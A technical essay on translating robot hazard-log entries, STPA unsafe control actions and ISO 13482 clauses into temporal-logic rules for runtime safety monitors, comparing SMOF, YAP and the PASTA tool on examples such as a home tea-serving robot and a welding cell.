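The definition does affect their rule for "not provided", because they define release in terms of until, as `¬(¬a U ¬c)`. The rule rejects the trace `–, C, A, –`, in which the command comes one step after the context has ended, under the standard definition but accepts it under "until and including". Their explanation of release in words matches the standard definition, so "including" is probably a slip. A tool that uses the standard operators will interpret the rule as intended, but someone who writes a monitor by hand from the paper's definitions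 might not.

### What "not provided" means

The larger disagreement is about what counts as not providing a command. Preventing the unsafe control action "the robot does not brake while a person is in its path" could require the robot to brake at every step while the person is there, or at least once before the person has gone. In the trace `–, C, CA, C, –`, the person is in the path for three steps and the robot brakes only at the second, which violates the every-step reading and satisfies the at-least-once reading.

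Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's rule is close to the every-step reading, but with a delay of one step. They explain the X as requiring the command at the next time step "without any delay". When Petzold and von Hanxleden quote the rule, they leave out the X and print `G( c → a )`. The two versions give different verdicts if the context and the command both last for the same single step. The version with X fails, because it requires the command one step later, and the version without X passes. The X may have been a sensible allowance for a controller that reads its sensors at one step and acts at the next, but it also requires a command at the next step even if the context has ended by then.

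Petzold and von Hanxleden choose the at-least-once reading because the every-step reading "already ensures" that the command is neither late nor stopped too soon. They are right. Their "too late" rule makes the controller start the command when the context begins, and their "stopped too soon" rule makes it continue for as long as the context lasts. Together, the two rules are equivalent to `G( c → a )`, which is the every-step reading. An analyst who uses that reading for "not provided" therefore has no separate way to express a command that is missing altogether.

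However, the 2024 paper's own tool, PASTA, does not follow this choice. The paper's appendix shows its output for a cruise control system, where it prints `G( c → a )` for both UCAs of type "not provided". The reason seems to be the next stage, where the tool builds a controller from the formulas. The tool cannot determine when during the context the command should come, so the controller it builds sends the command at the first step and then stays in a state that keeps sending it. This controller satisfies both readings, but an engineer who copied the printed formulas into a monitor for another controller would unknowingly enforce the stricter one.

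Petzold and von Hanxleden write in *Safe Behavior Model Synthesis* (2025) that the UCA types have no official interpretation, and that it remains to be seen whether STPA users will accept the paper's interpretation.

The choice probably depends more on the hardware than on the logic. Brakes work only while the controller keeps applying them, so a rule about braking needs the every-step reading. A hob zone stays off after one message, so at-least-once is enough for UCA-2, "The robot does not switch off an unattended hob zone". Under the every-step reading, the robot would send the same radio message ten times a second until the zone reported that it was off. An analyst can record whether the command must be sustained when splitting the UCA into parts, so whoever writes the formula doesn't have to guess.

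### Running the rules on a robot

Petzold and von Hanxleden wrote their rules for model checking, in which software searches every possible behaviour of a model for a violation, so a formula can refer to the next step or to "eventually". A shield on a robot has only the current sensor values, the command that the planner proposes, and a memory of earlier steps. It must judge each command before the robot carries it out, so it cannot wait for more information.

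A shield can use the rule for "provided" unchanged because it needs only current values. The rule for "stopped too soon" refers to the next step, so it must be shifted back by one. If the context held and the robot was sending the command at the previous step, and the context still holds, the robot must still be sending the command. The other four rules need more work.

The "too early" rule has the most serious problem. It forbids the command at the last step before the context begins, but a shield can't identify that step until the context has begun. Petzold and von Hanxleden ran into this problem and could not build the rule into their generated controllers. In the 2025 paper, they say this is not a problem because their other translation rules already keep a generated controller from sending commands early. That may well be true of a controller built from the rules, but a shield has to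 guard a planner that somebody else wrote or trained.

The rule also misses commands that come more than one step early. Suppose the home robot has a further UCA, invented like the others:

- UCA-3: The robot opens its gripper too early, before the cup is standing on the table.

At ten steps a second, a single command to open the gripper, issued two steps early, gives the trace `A, –, C`. The formula constrains only the middle step, which has no command, so the trace passes. In those 0.2 seconds the cup can fall almost 20 cm, and its landing on the table makes the context true.

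A shield can instead enforce the rule that a command may start only while its context holds. Here, the robot may start opening the gripper only when the cup is already on the table. Unlike the older `a → c`, this rule lets a command continue after the context ends, as Petzold and von Hanxleden wanted. It is stricter than their rule in that it also rejects a command whose context never becomes true, which seems right for a gripper holding hot tea.

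Some early commands need a change to the table instead. In Thomas's thesis, operators of a nuclear plant must close a steam valve after a tube has burst, but closing it while the pressure is still high can damage equipment. The context, a burst tube, already holds when the early command is given, so no rule about commands that precede the context will detect it. Adding pressure to the table as a variable turns the problem into an ordinary UCA of type "provided", in which the operator closes the valve while the tube is burst and the pressure is high.

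The rule for "not provided" contains an "eventually", so a monitor for UCA-2 can't report a violation while the hob is on and unattended. It can report one only once that context ends without a command, for example when the person comes back into the kitchen and turns the knob, and by then the danger is over.

A deadline solves this. Thomas words one of his train-door UCAs as a command "more than X seconds after" the train stops in an emergency, so an analyst can put the deadline in the UCA itself. For UCA-2, the rule could be that whenever a zone becomes unattended while on, within 600 seconds either the robot sends `switch_off` or the context ends. A program can check this by starting a timer when the context begins, cancelling it if the robot sends the command or the context ends, and raising the alarm if the timer runs out. A shield would send the command itself shortly before the timer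 runs out.

The mathematics of such limits is well understood. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes that a finite stretch of trace is enough to decide an STL formula if all its time intervals are bounded. Monitors of this kind are also used in simulations. *Temporal Property-driven Design Space Exploration with Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes one that checks five timed properties of a water pump during each run, including that the pump must not stay on while methane is at a hazardous level.

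With deadlines, "too late" and "not provided" have the same form and differ only in the time allowed. The published "too late" rule requires the command at the step where the context begins, which leaves no time for a camera to process an image or a radio to connect. Unlike the original "not provided" rule, the version with a deadline does not count a context that ends by itself as a violation, so the robot does not break the rule if the person returns to the hob after three minutes. When even a short context is dangerous, such as a child running past the arm, the deadline has to be shorter than the context is likely to last.

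If the robot reads `zone_on` directly from the hob's current, each brief drop to zero at a low setting ends the context and resets the timer. The hob could then stay on all night without the timer reaching 600 seconds. The delay before treating a zone as off, which UCA-1 already needs, also prevents this.

The rule is also satisfied as soon as the robot sends the message, whether or not the hob receives it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) repeats the handbook's distinction between scenarios in which the controller issues an unsafe command and those in which the process does not receive or execute a command properly. A second timer on the context alone would cover a lost message. It would raise an alarm if the zone was still on and unattended some seconds after the command, and the robot could then try again or call someone.

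Shifting the "applied too long" rule back by one step makes it behave badly in a shield. Suppose the robot also pours drinks, and the planner keeps sending `pour` after the cup is full. The shield blocks the command because the robot was pouring one step earlier and the cup is now full. At the next step, the planner sends `pour` again. The robot was not pouring one step earlier, because the shield had blocked it, so the rule no longer applies and the command goes through. The tea stops for only a tenth of a second before the robot resumes pouring and the cup overflows. A usable rule has to store the fact that the robot was pouring when the cup became full, and keep the command blocked until there is a cup to fill again.

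The next table gives rewritten rules for all the types. These rules are new, not taken from either pair of researchers, and have not been run in any tool or on any robot. They use two operators that refer to the past. `Y p` means that `p` held at the previous step, and it is false at the first step of a trace. `p S q`, read "p since q", means that `q` held at some step up to now and `p` has held at every step after it. `start(p)` is short for `p ∧ ¬Y p`, so it is true only at the step where `p` begins. `F[0,d]` means "within d seconds".

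| Type | Problem with the revised rule at runtime | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | None | `G( c → ¬a )` |
| Not provided | Has no deadline | `G( start(c) → F[0,d] (a ∨ ¬c) )` |
| Too late | Leaves no time to react | The same, with a shorter `d` |
| Too early | Needs the next value of the context | `G( start(a) → c )` |
| Applied too long | Blocks the command for one step only | `G( (¬c ∧ (¬c S (c ∧ a))) → ¬a )` |
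| Stopped too soon | None, once shifted back | `G( (c ∧ Y(c ∧ a)) → a )` |

In a shield, `a` in these formulas has to mean the command that reaches the hardware, not the one the planner requested. Otherwise a planner could get past the "too early" rule by repeating a request, because the shield would block the first request and the second would no longer count as the start of a command.

### Desired control actions and the cruise control test

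A robot that never sends a command satisfies four of the six revised rules in every context. The other two, "not provided" and "too late", require it to act only in a dangerous context. Petzold and von Hanxleden address this with desired control actions (DCAs). A DCA specifies a context in which the controller should, or should not, send a command for the system to do its job. Analysts already go through every context to find UCAs, so they can record the DCAs at the same time.

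DCAs have only the types "provided" and "not provided", and each uses the formula for the opposite UCA type. For example, a UCA of type "not provided" and a DCA of type "provided" share a formula because both mean that the command must be given. Similarly, the generated requirement for opening train doors in Thomas's slides separates behaviour required for safety, such as opening the doors when they are closing on someone and the train has stopped, from behaviour required for function, such as opening them when the train has stopped at a platform.

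For the home robot, a first DCA might read:

- DCA-1: The robot leaves the kitchen when it has a finished drink on its tray and every hob zone is off or attended.

With a limit of 60 seconds, DCA-1 becomes:

`G( start(ready_to_go) → F[0,60s] (leave_kitchen ∨ ¬ready_to_go) )`

Here `ready_to_go` stands for the whole context. A robot that never leaves the kitchen would never violate UCA-1, but it would violate DCA-1 within a minute of the first drink being ready. The result would be a cold cup of tea, so the violation belongs in a performance report, and a shield shouldn't make the robot leave the kitchen to prevent it. Petzold and von Hanxleden leave open whether writing DCAs is part of a safety analyst's job.

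The 2025 paper tests the whole method on a simplified adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The controller can accelerate, decelerate or stop. Its process model has a single variable, the distance to the car ahead, with four values that run from "stop" to "accelerate". The paper covers five UCAs. Two are accelerating at braking distance and continuing to accelerate after the distance is no longer large enough. The other three occur at braking distance, when the controller doesn't decelerate, decelerates too late or stops decelerating too soon.

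From these results, PASTA generated a state machine with four states, one for each command and one in which the controller sends nothing. The researchers built two LEGO robots with wheels and an ultrasonic sensor to act as the cars. They programmed the first to drive ahead and change its speed several times, and the second ran the generated controller. They had to write the rest of the code by hand, including the parts that read the sensor, work out the safe distance and set the motor speed. They report that the controller worked as intended.

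They also tried a cruise control that keeps to a desired speed, and a railway case in which two trains meet on a single track, dock so that passengers can change trains, then undock and drive back. The railway controller has eleven states, and the researchers again report safe behaviour in several scenarios with the LEGO robots. These results are encouraging but qualitative, and the same two people wrote the translation rules and ran the tests. The cruise control is an easy case for the translation because the whole context comes from one distance reading, whereas UCA-1 depends on whether anybody is attending to the hob.

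## Turning hazard log entries into safety rules with margins and responses

Log entry 7 does not specify a command, so the translation rules for UCAs do not apply to it. Its mitigation is only "slow or stop the arm", so an engineer still has to determine how early the arm should start to slow, whether the safety component can slow it in every situation, and when the arm may speed up again.

Two research groups have built tools for this kind of entry. SMOF (Safety MOnitoring Framework), from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, deals mainly with margins and what the safety component can do. YAP, from the University of York, also covers the return to normal operation and chooses between alternative responses.

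### From a hazard line to an invariant

SMOF normally starts from HAZOP-UML. HAZOP is a technique from the process industries in which analysts combine a parameter such as temperature with a guide word such as "more" and ask what could happen. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) replaces the parameters with elements of UML diagrams, such as the conditions for a task and the messages between person and robot. Software engineers draw these diagrams to show who does what and in which order.

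Guiochet's running example is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps frail patients stand up, walk and sit down. One condition for standing up is that the battery has enough charge to help the patient stand up and sit down again. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the robot starts with too little charge. The robot then stops partway, and the patient may fall. In the table entry for this deviation, Guiochet recommends calculating the worst-case consumption beforehand and using the lower bound of the charge estimate.

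An engineer could turn that line into a rule that the walker must not start lifting unless the lower bound covers the worst case. The rule has to act before the lift because stopping halfway is itself the hazard. Another recommendation is to set safety margins on the walker's maximum and minimum height, with monitoring. *Elicitation of Executable Safety Rules for Critical Autonomous Systems* also uses an assistive walking robot as its case study. It uses a HAZOP-UML analysis to derive rules that a monitor can enforce while the robot runs.

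In SMOF, the engineer rewrites each suitable hazard as an invariant, a formula over observable variables that must stay true. Many hazards are excluded before or during this step. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) gives the first two figures for a KUKA factory robot, and *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) gives the rest. The second robot, from the French company Sterela, measures the lamps along airport runways at night.

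| | KUKA factory robot | Sterela runway robot |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with non-zero severity | About 100 | 97 |
| Reduced to | 13 invariants | 10 hazards |
| Within the monitor's reach | 7 invariants | 4 hazards |

The 97 lines for the runway robot came from 1,623 possible deviations. Of the six hazards that the monitor could not address, five were assigned to operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm that the runway is closed to planes. The sixth, debris falling off the robot, was assigned to the mechanical design.

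Masson points out that no method exists for turning a hazard into an invariant, so the result depends on the analyst's expertise. One of the four monitored hazards was that nobody could clear the robot off the runway for an emergency landing. Having the robot drive itself away would have required certifying its navigation, battery, sensors and motors for that purpose, so the analysts decided that the operator should fetch it. The operator needs to know the robot's position, which the robot regularly transmits, so the invariant became "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational".

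### A platform with an arm

The KUKA robot is a mobile platform with an arm, and one of its invariants is that the arm must not be extended when the platform moves faster than a set limit. Masson's reconstruction first divides speed into three numbered ranges, with 0 below the margin, 1 inside the margin and 2 at or above the limit. The arm is either folded or extended. Of the six resulting states, only speed 2 with the arm extended is catastrophic. A warning state is one from which the robot can reach the catastrophic state in a single step. The model also includes the physical constraint that speed cannot jump from 0 to 2.

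The engineer then lists each intervention with its effect and preconditions. Braking keeps the speed from rising to the next range, but only if the speed has just entered the margin. If the speed has been in the margin for longer, it might be only slightly below the limit, and the brakes would act too late. Locking the arm keeps it folded, but only if it is already folded.

In SMOF, a strategy assigns interventions to warning states. SMOF searches for a strategy that meets two kinds of requirement, both written in CTL, a temporal logic for branching futures. `AG` means "at every step of every possible future" and `EF` means "at some step of at least one possible future".

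```
Safety:                    AG ¬catastrophic
Simple permissiveness:     EF s       for every non-catastrophic state s
Universal permissiveness:  AG EF s    for every non-catastrophic state s
```

Simple permissiveness requires every harmless state to be reachable from the start. Universal permissiveness, SMOF's default, requires each to remain reachable whatever has happened so far. LTL can't express either requirement, because its formulas are evaluated on one trace at a time and both requirements depend on which other traces are possible. The SMOF tool builds a tree of candidate strategies, tests them with the model checker NuSMV, and abandons branches that cannot succeed.

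With braking alone, the search finds nothing. A safe strategy does exist, which is to brake whenever the speed enters the margin, but then the platform can never travel fast, even with its arm folded. After the engineers added the arm lock, the tool found exactly one strategy:

| Platform speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| 0: below the margin | Safe | Safe |
| 1: inside the margin | Warning: lock the arm | Warning: brake |
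| 2: at or above the limit | Warning: lock the arm | Catastrophic |

The 2016 slides swap the two interventions, so the monitor locks the arm when it is already extended. That lock has no effect under the slides' own precondition, and a robot programmed from the slides would accelerate into the catastrophic state.

### When no strategy exists

A failed search can mean that the interventions are too weak or that the permissiveness requirement is too strict. The interventions were too weak for another KUKA invariant, which prohibited the robot from tilting a box in its gripper beyond a certain angle because parts could fall out of the open top. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not stop an already tilted gripper from closing on a box. The engineers first weakened the invariant to exclude the storage area, where their industrial partner considered falling parts less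 dangerous. Later, an intervention that locks the gripper open made the original invariant enforceable. Engineers who weaken a safety requirement because a search fails should record the decision in the hazard log, with the name of the person responsible for it.

The runway robot's only intervention for prohibited zones was a full stop, which leaves it standing near the zone with no way to drive off. A person then has to walk out and move the robot before it can work again. This fails universal permissiveness but satisfies simple permissiveness, which Masson accepted. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* confirms that the generic permissiveness requirement is often why the search finds no solution. Masson's thesis therefore lets engineers list the functions that must remain available, and adds tools that diagnose a failed search and suggest new interventions.

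Collision avoidance on the runway was harder because the robot has to work inside the warning region. It measures a lamp by passing a sensor 15 to 20 cm above it, but must keep away from people and vehicles. The engineers added a laser scanner to distinguish low obstacles from high ones, and an intervention that prevents the robot from steering further towards the lamps. The tool found a strategy for a simplified model with one obstacle and 16 warning states. A realistic model with several obstacles had 94 warning states. One version of the search could not finish in a reasonable time, and a faster version ran for four minutes and found no strategy. Masson then wrote a strategy by hand, based on the simplified model, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and universally permissive.

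### Log entry 7 in numbered ranges

The home robot's log entry 7 fits the same scheme. All the numbers here are invented, including the 0.9 m limit, and how to calculate a defensible one is a separate problem. The invariant is that the arm must not be at working speed while the nearest person is less than 0.9 m away. With a margin of 0.6 m, the ranges and a strategy worked out by hand look like this:

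| Distance to the nearest person | Arm speed 0: below working speed | Arm speed 1: working speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2: 1.5 m or more | Safe | Safe |
| 1: from 0.9 m to under 1.5 m | Warning: cap | Warning: brake |
| 0: under 0.9 m | Warning: cap | Catastrophic |

The monitor has two interventions. `brake` brings the arm below working speed before the distance can drop another range, provided the arm is at working speed and the person has only just come within 1.5 m. `cap` refuses any command that would bring the arm up to working speed, provided the arm is still below it. Together they cut every transition into the catastrophic state. The strategy is also universally permissive because the person can walk away, after which the arm may work at full speed again. In the notation used for UCAs, the two rules are:

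```
G( (distance < 1.5 m ∧ arm_at_working_speed) → brake )
G( (distance < 1.5 m ∧ ¬arm_at_working_speed) → cap )
```

An experienced engineer could have written these without a model checker, but going through the steps exposes missing interventions. A monitor that can only brake cannot prevent the planner from starting a fast movement when a person is standing 0.7 m from a parked arm, and one that can only refuse commands cannot slow an arm that is already moving fast when a person walks up to it. No safe strategy exists in either case. An emergency stop that needs a manual reset would be safe, but it would pass only simple permissiveness, and the robot would stop while holding the tea whenever somebody walked past and stay stopped until someone reset it.

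Stopping may not even be safe after contact. Masson cites earlier research finding that most accidents between people and robots involve crushing someone against an object, and a robot that shuts down at that moment keeps the person trapped. Log entry 7 would need another intervention for this case, such as letting the arm go slack, but the cup in the robot's hand complicates that too.

The margin can also be too narrow. Suppose the camera and software need 0.1 seconds to register the person and the arm needs another 0.2 seconds to slow down. If the person and the arm approach each other at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.48 m in that time, which fits within the 0.6 m margin. At 2.5 m/s it shrinks by 0.75 m, and the person is inside the 0.9 m limit before the arm has slowed. The model checker cannot detect this, because the model contains only the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and the assumption that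 `brake` works in time. The same strategy would also pass the check with a margin of 6 cm. Masson leaves the size of the margin to a worst-case analysis of the robot's dynamics and the monitor's reaction time.

The model also assumes that the distance changes by one range at a time. A person who comes round a door frame may first appear to the camera at 0.7 m, so the distance jumps from range 2 to range 0 and the arm has no warning. If the engineer removes the assumption, both states with a distant person become warning states, and the only safe strategy is to keep the arm slow all the time. One remedy is to measure the distance to the nearest person or the nearest spot the camera can't see, whichever is shorter. The arm would then move slowly near doorways and at normal speed elsewhere.

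Invariants can also require incompatible actions. SMOF handles each invariant separately, then merges the models and checks pairs of interventions that the engineer has declared incompatible. The check found no conflicts among the runway robot's four invariants. The home robot might have one, because log entry 8, about the hot drink sliding off the tray, led to a rule on tilt and acceleration. If the robot's arm is steadying the tray when a person approaches, one rule requires hard braking, which the tray rule forbids. Gentler braking over 0.5 seconds would satisfy both, but at 1.6 m/s the margin would have to grow from 0.6 m to almost a metre.

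Universal permissiveness does not guarantee a useful robot either, because it requires only that the arm return to working speed in some possible future. A strategy still satisfies it if the arm stays slow all evening because the resident is sitting 1.2 m away.

### Risk factors and the way back

SMOF's rules for log entry 7 end the intervention as soon as the person is 1.5 m away again. Someone shifting from foot to foot at about that distance would make the arm speed up and slow down repeatedly. The method from York instead makes the return to normal operation a separate step with its own condition. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes the method's tool, and *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) applies it to a welding cell at a British company.

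In the cell, an operator places a workpiece on a bench, and a robot arm carries it to a spot welder and back. YAP represents each hazard as a risk factor, a small state machine with four main phases. For the hazard "operator close to the welding spot while the robot and welder are working", the phases are:

- Inactive: nobody is near the welding spot, or the machines are off.
- Active: a range finder has detected the operator there during welding.
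- Mitigated: the controller has stopped the robot and welder and told the operator to leave, and the range finder no longer detects anyone close.
- Mishap: the arm has hit the operator or a spark has burned them.

The analyst gives each hazard a detection condition, one or more mitigations and a resumption condition. The cell may resume only once the operator has left the safeguarded area, and the written requirement also includes a reset procedure. Other cases in the hazard table have less restrictive responses. For example, if the operator reaches onto the workbench while the robot is elsewhere, the robot may still bring a workpiece there, but with limited power and force.

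YAP generates two predicates for each hazard, one for the operator's true position and one for the range finder's reading. This keeps the true context, which STPA requires, alongside the sensed context that a controller has to use. The model can then include a 5% chance that the range finder fails to detect the operator.

A controller can't stop people from walking into the cell, so Gleirscher verifies two weaker properties instead of "the hazard never occurs". The controller must respond to every detected hazard by mitigating it and then resuming work, and the probability of a mishap must stay below a bound. For log entry 7, the controller might slow the arm when a person comes within 1.5 m and allow working speed again only after the person has been at least 1.8 m away for three seconds. The extra distance and the delay prevent the repeated switching.

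### Choosing a controller for the welding cell

YAP outputs a Markov decision process, a model in which some steps are choices and others happen by chance. A policy fixes the choice in every state, and the probabilistic model checker PRISM searches for the policy that does best on chosen criteria. When an operator is in the safeguarded area, for example, the controller could monitor speed and separation, or make a monitored stop or an emergency stop. The analyst scores each option for disruption, nuisance and effort.

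Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models, adding one hazard or accident at a time. The largest has seven risk factors, which combine into 122 risk states, and the complete model has 21,670 states. PRISM took less than a minute to find each policy. The measure of safety was the probability of reaching a safe state without an accident, starting from a state in which the controller has sensed a hazard. The results for the largest model vary with the starting state:

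| What PRISM optimised | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the safety controller, and finishing the tasks | 0 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Productivity, and finishing the tasks | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| The controller's effort and nuisance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lowest value of 0 means that the policy is certain to end in an accident from at least one hazardous state. The third criterion gave a perfect score in six of the seven models, and its lowest value in the seventh was 0.95. Gleirscher and Calinescu explain that the other two criteria also reward the robot's and the operator's actions, and that these rewards compete with those for reducing risk.

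The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look because they cover only what happens after the controller has sensed a hazard. They leave out the moments when the range finder misses the operator. PRISM also chooses actions for everyone in the model, including the operator, so a policy is safe only if the operator acts as the model assumes. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge this and suggest using game-theoretic models to address it. They had not yet turned a policy into a program or run one in the cell.

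The probabilities were the researchers' best guesses, because they could not collect data from the factory. The two 2020 papers give different figures for the same cell. If an operator gets too close to the welder and the controller misses the hazard or fails to handle it in time, the chance of a mishap is 20% in one paper and 5% in the other. The chance that the operator enters when they shouldn't is 10% and 20%, respectively. The numbers are only examples for a demonstration, but anyone who reports an accident probability from such a model should show how much it changes when the guesses change.

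### What each method needs from the analyst

SMOF requires fewer numbers. The analyst supplies the ranges, the physical links between variables, and the preconditions and effects of the interventions. SMOF then gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the robot can reach the catastrophic state under those assumptions. The hardest judgements are how to word the invariant before the search and how large to make the margin after it. The analysis omits sensor failures unless somebody models them, so the engineers have to make the monitor's sensors reliable by other means.

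YAP needs a model of the whole task, including what people do. The analyst also has to provide probabilities, severities, scores for each response, and tables that rate how much the risk changes between activities. One table rates the change from welding to exchanging a workpiece as an improvement of 2, on a scale the analyst invented. It can also be unclear whether a higher score is better or worse. In the tool paper, the mildest response has a disruption score of 9 and the emergency stop has 2, which looks backwards. The researchers probably treated a higher score as better because PRISM restricts minimisation and they had to maximise costs instead. But the other paper gives an emergency stop for a different hazard a disruption score of 10.

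For log entry 7, SMOF's ranges and interventions are the better starting point because the hazard depends on two measurable quantities, and a wrong guess about probabilities could hide a real gap. A factory could at least count how often operators step into a welding cell, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a resident reaches past a robot arm. YAP's detection, mitigation and resumption conditions are still worth adding to the hazard log as three columns, even if nobody runs the optimiser.

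## Turning clauses of safety standards into rules

An engineer who is unsure what "too close" means in log entry 7 can ask the people who wrote it, because they work on the robot. A committee writes a safety standard for robots its members have never seen, and the standard must also cover batteries, test reports and warning labels. A monitor can't check most of the standard's sentences, and many of the others let the manufacturer choose the numbers.

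### Five kinds of clause

An engineer can start with the verb in each clause. In ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), usually known as ISO 13482, "shall" indicates a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. But many of the requirements are duties for the manufacturer. The chapter on risk assessment, for example, uses "shall" often, but all the work it requires belongs to the design stage. The engineer therefore also has to check who must comply with a clause, and when.

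| Kind of clause | Example | Who or what must comply | Formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | The robot's hand moves at less than 250 mm/s | The running robot | Yes |
| Required function | The robot stops when a person enters a set space | The running robot | Yes |
| Design measure | The drives are too weak for the arm to crush anyone | The designers | Rarely |
| Process duty | Identify the hazards of each new design | The manufacturer | No |
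| Information for users | A sign warns people to keep away from the arm | The manufacturer, then the user | No |

The weak drives and the warning sign are examples from Jacobs's *Safety Requirements for Industrial and Service Robots*, a set of slides from a German research institute. One design measure in the slides does yield a formula. Care-O-bot 3, a household robot, folds its arm behind its back while a person takes something from its tray. Jacobs lists this under inherently safe design, but software has to keep the arm folded, so `G( serving → arm_folded )` works as a rule. The same slide also lists the robot's soft textile cover, which involves no behavior for a monitor to check.

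Process duties can still supply test cases. ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to consider people and animals jumping in front of the robot from the side when they identify hazards. The person who came round a door frame in the log entry 7 example is a similar case. Other process duties concern verification. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 replaced a broad overview of verification methods with a strict duty to verify and validate, and an annex now matches individual requirements to methods. The annex can show an engineer how someone will later test the function behind a formula, though it won't produce the formula itself.

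### Which edition of ISO 13482 applies

ISO published the first edition of ISO 13482 in February 2014 and confirmed it in 2020. In June 2026, ISO still listed that edition as current but due for revision, with the second edition awaiting approval. In early August, the Serbian standards body also still listed the 2014 edition as published. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a page from the testing company Intertek, advertises a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". The new edition may have come out since the summer, or Intertek may be preparing its customers early. For late 2026, the 2014 edition is the one to use, but anyone about to certify a robot should check ISO's catalogue first.

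The edition matters because the clause numbers change. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the second edition of ISO 13482, moves the clause on restarting the robot from 5.4 to 4.3 and uses 5.4 for physical stress from wearable robots. If a hazard log cites only "ISO 13482, 5.4" for its restart rule, the citation could soon point to the wrong clause.

The draft is also limited primarily to human safety, whereas the 2014 edition covers harm to pets and property where appropriate. A rule that stops the robot for a cat therefore has a clear basis in the 2014 edition but perhaps none in the draft.

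Most hazard clauses in the draft have separate headings for safe design, safeguarding, information for use, and verification, so much of the engineer's sorting is already done. In both versions, chapter 6 covers the control system, including stopping, speed, force and the robot's operating space, and probably contains most of the physical limits and required functions.

### One speed limit, four formulas

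A numeric limit is easy to turn into a rule, but ISO 13482 cannot always provide one. The 2014 edition notes that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions existed at the time. It defines a safety-related speed limit as the highest speed that a point on the robot may reach "without creating an unacceptable risk". The draft defines a "hazardous speed" as one that creates such a risk. With either definition, the risk assessment has to supply the speed value for the formula.

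*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015) shows how much can depend on filling that gap. The researchers drew up requirements for a robot that hands objects to people, based on ISO 13482 and earlier work. One requires the robot to stay "within allowable maximum values" to avoid dangerous unintentional collisions. They took a speed of 250 mm/s from the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 and implemented the requirement in four ways. Here is how each version judges a hand moving at 400 mm/s:

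| What happens | Always under 250 mm/s | Under 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Under 250 mm/s in any collision | Under 250 mm/s in a collision with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody and nothing is near | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The hand passes 5 cm from the person's face | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The hand knocks over a vase, with nobody near | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
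| The hand hits the person | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The researchers were testing code in simulation, where it is useful to learn after a collision that the hand was moving too fast. A shield would have to predict the collision to enforce either of the last two versions, and the second also needs a margin, as log entry 7 did. The first version is the simplest to enforce, but it keeps the robot slow all the time.

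The 250 mm/s figure also comes from a standard for factories. ISO 13482 has a footnote to some of the standards it cites, including one on approach speeds, that requires manufacturers to consider whether the data suit the intended users, especially elderly people and children. It seems fair to ask the same about 250 mm/s for a frail person with a cup of hot tea.

Requirements that omit time limits cause similar problems. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) requires a handover robot to reach a decision within "a threshold of time" but gives no figure. The formula that the researchers checked appears to leave out the deadline, so a very slow robot would still satisfy it. Model checking gave a probability of 0.998 that the formula was satisfied, and the remaining 0.2% matched a known runtime error.

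Traffic law is full of such wording, and researchers have spent years formalising it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found individual rules in LTL, STL and higher-order logic, but no comprehensive set. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, cites many more formalisations, including one by Maierhofer and colleagues, who wrote interstate traffic rules in temporal logic and used legal commentary to define the vague terms. The choice of a threshold therefore does not rest on the programmer's opinion alone, and anyone who disagrees with it can argue about how the commentary was read.

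Service robots have little comparable commentary. The closest equivalent in ISO 13482 may be its informative annexes, one of which gives an example of how to implement a safeguarded space. Such an example is not a requirement, but citing it is better than giving no reason for a number. Engineers who pick one of the four speed rules should record which one they chose, where the 250 mm/s came from, and why they rejected the other three.

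### From a definition to a stop rule

ISO 13482 also defines a "protective stop space". The robot "will perform a protective stop if a safety-related object enters it". Because this is a definition, it does not require the home robot to have such a space, but the robot must behave this way if its designers use one.

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) separates the spatial and temporal aspects of each traffic rule before formalising it, and the same split works here. The spatial part is whether a safety-related object is inside the space. The standard defines a safety-related object as a human, a domestic animal or property that needs protection, and it allows the space to be static or dynamic. The home robot's designers might define the space as everything within 0.9 m of the arm, so that it moves with the arm. They might count people and the cat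 as safety-related objects but not the crockery, because the robot could not pick up a cup if it had to stop near one.

The temporal part is the order of events, in which an object enters and the robot stops:

`G( start(in_stop_space) → protective_stop )`

This rule means that whenever a person or the cat enters the stop space, the robot makes a protective stop. The predicate for entering the stop space has to use positions relative to the arm. Otherwise, when the robot drives up to a sleeping cat, the software could conclude that nothing had entered, because the cat hadn't moved.

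The formula follows the wording closely but is too weak. Suppose the resident walks into the space and stays there. The robot stops, then starts moving again a second later. The formula remains true throughout because nobody has entered since the stop. ISO 13482 covers restarting in a separate clause, which an engineer who translates only the definition will miss.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) includes a requirement that covers both halves. The robot must stop when something interrupts a light curtain or somebody presses the emergency stop, and the system "shall not permit motion to resume until a manual reset is acknowledged". With the "since" operator from the rewritten UCA rules, the second half becomes:

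`G( (¬reset S protective_stop) → ¬move )`

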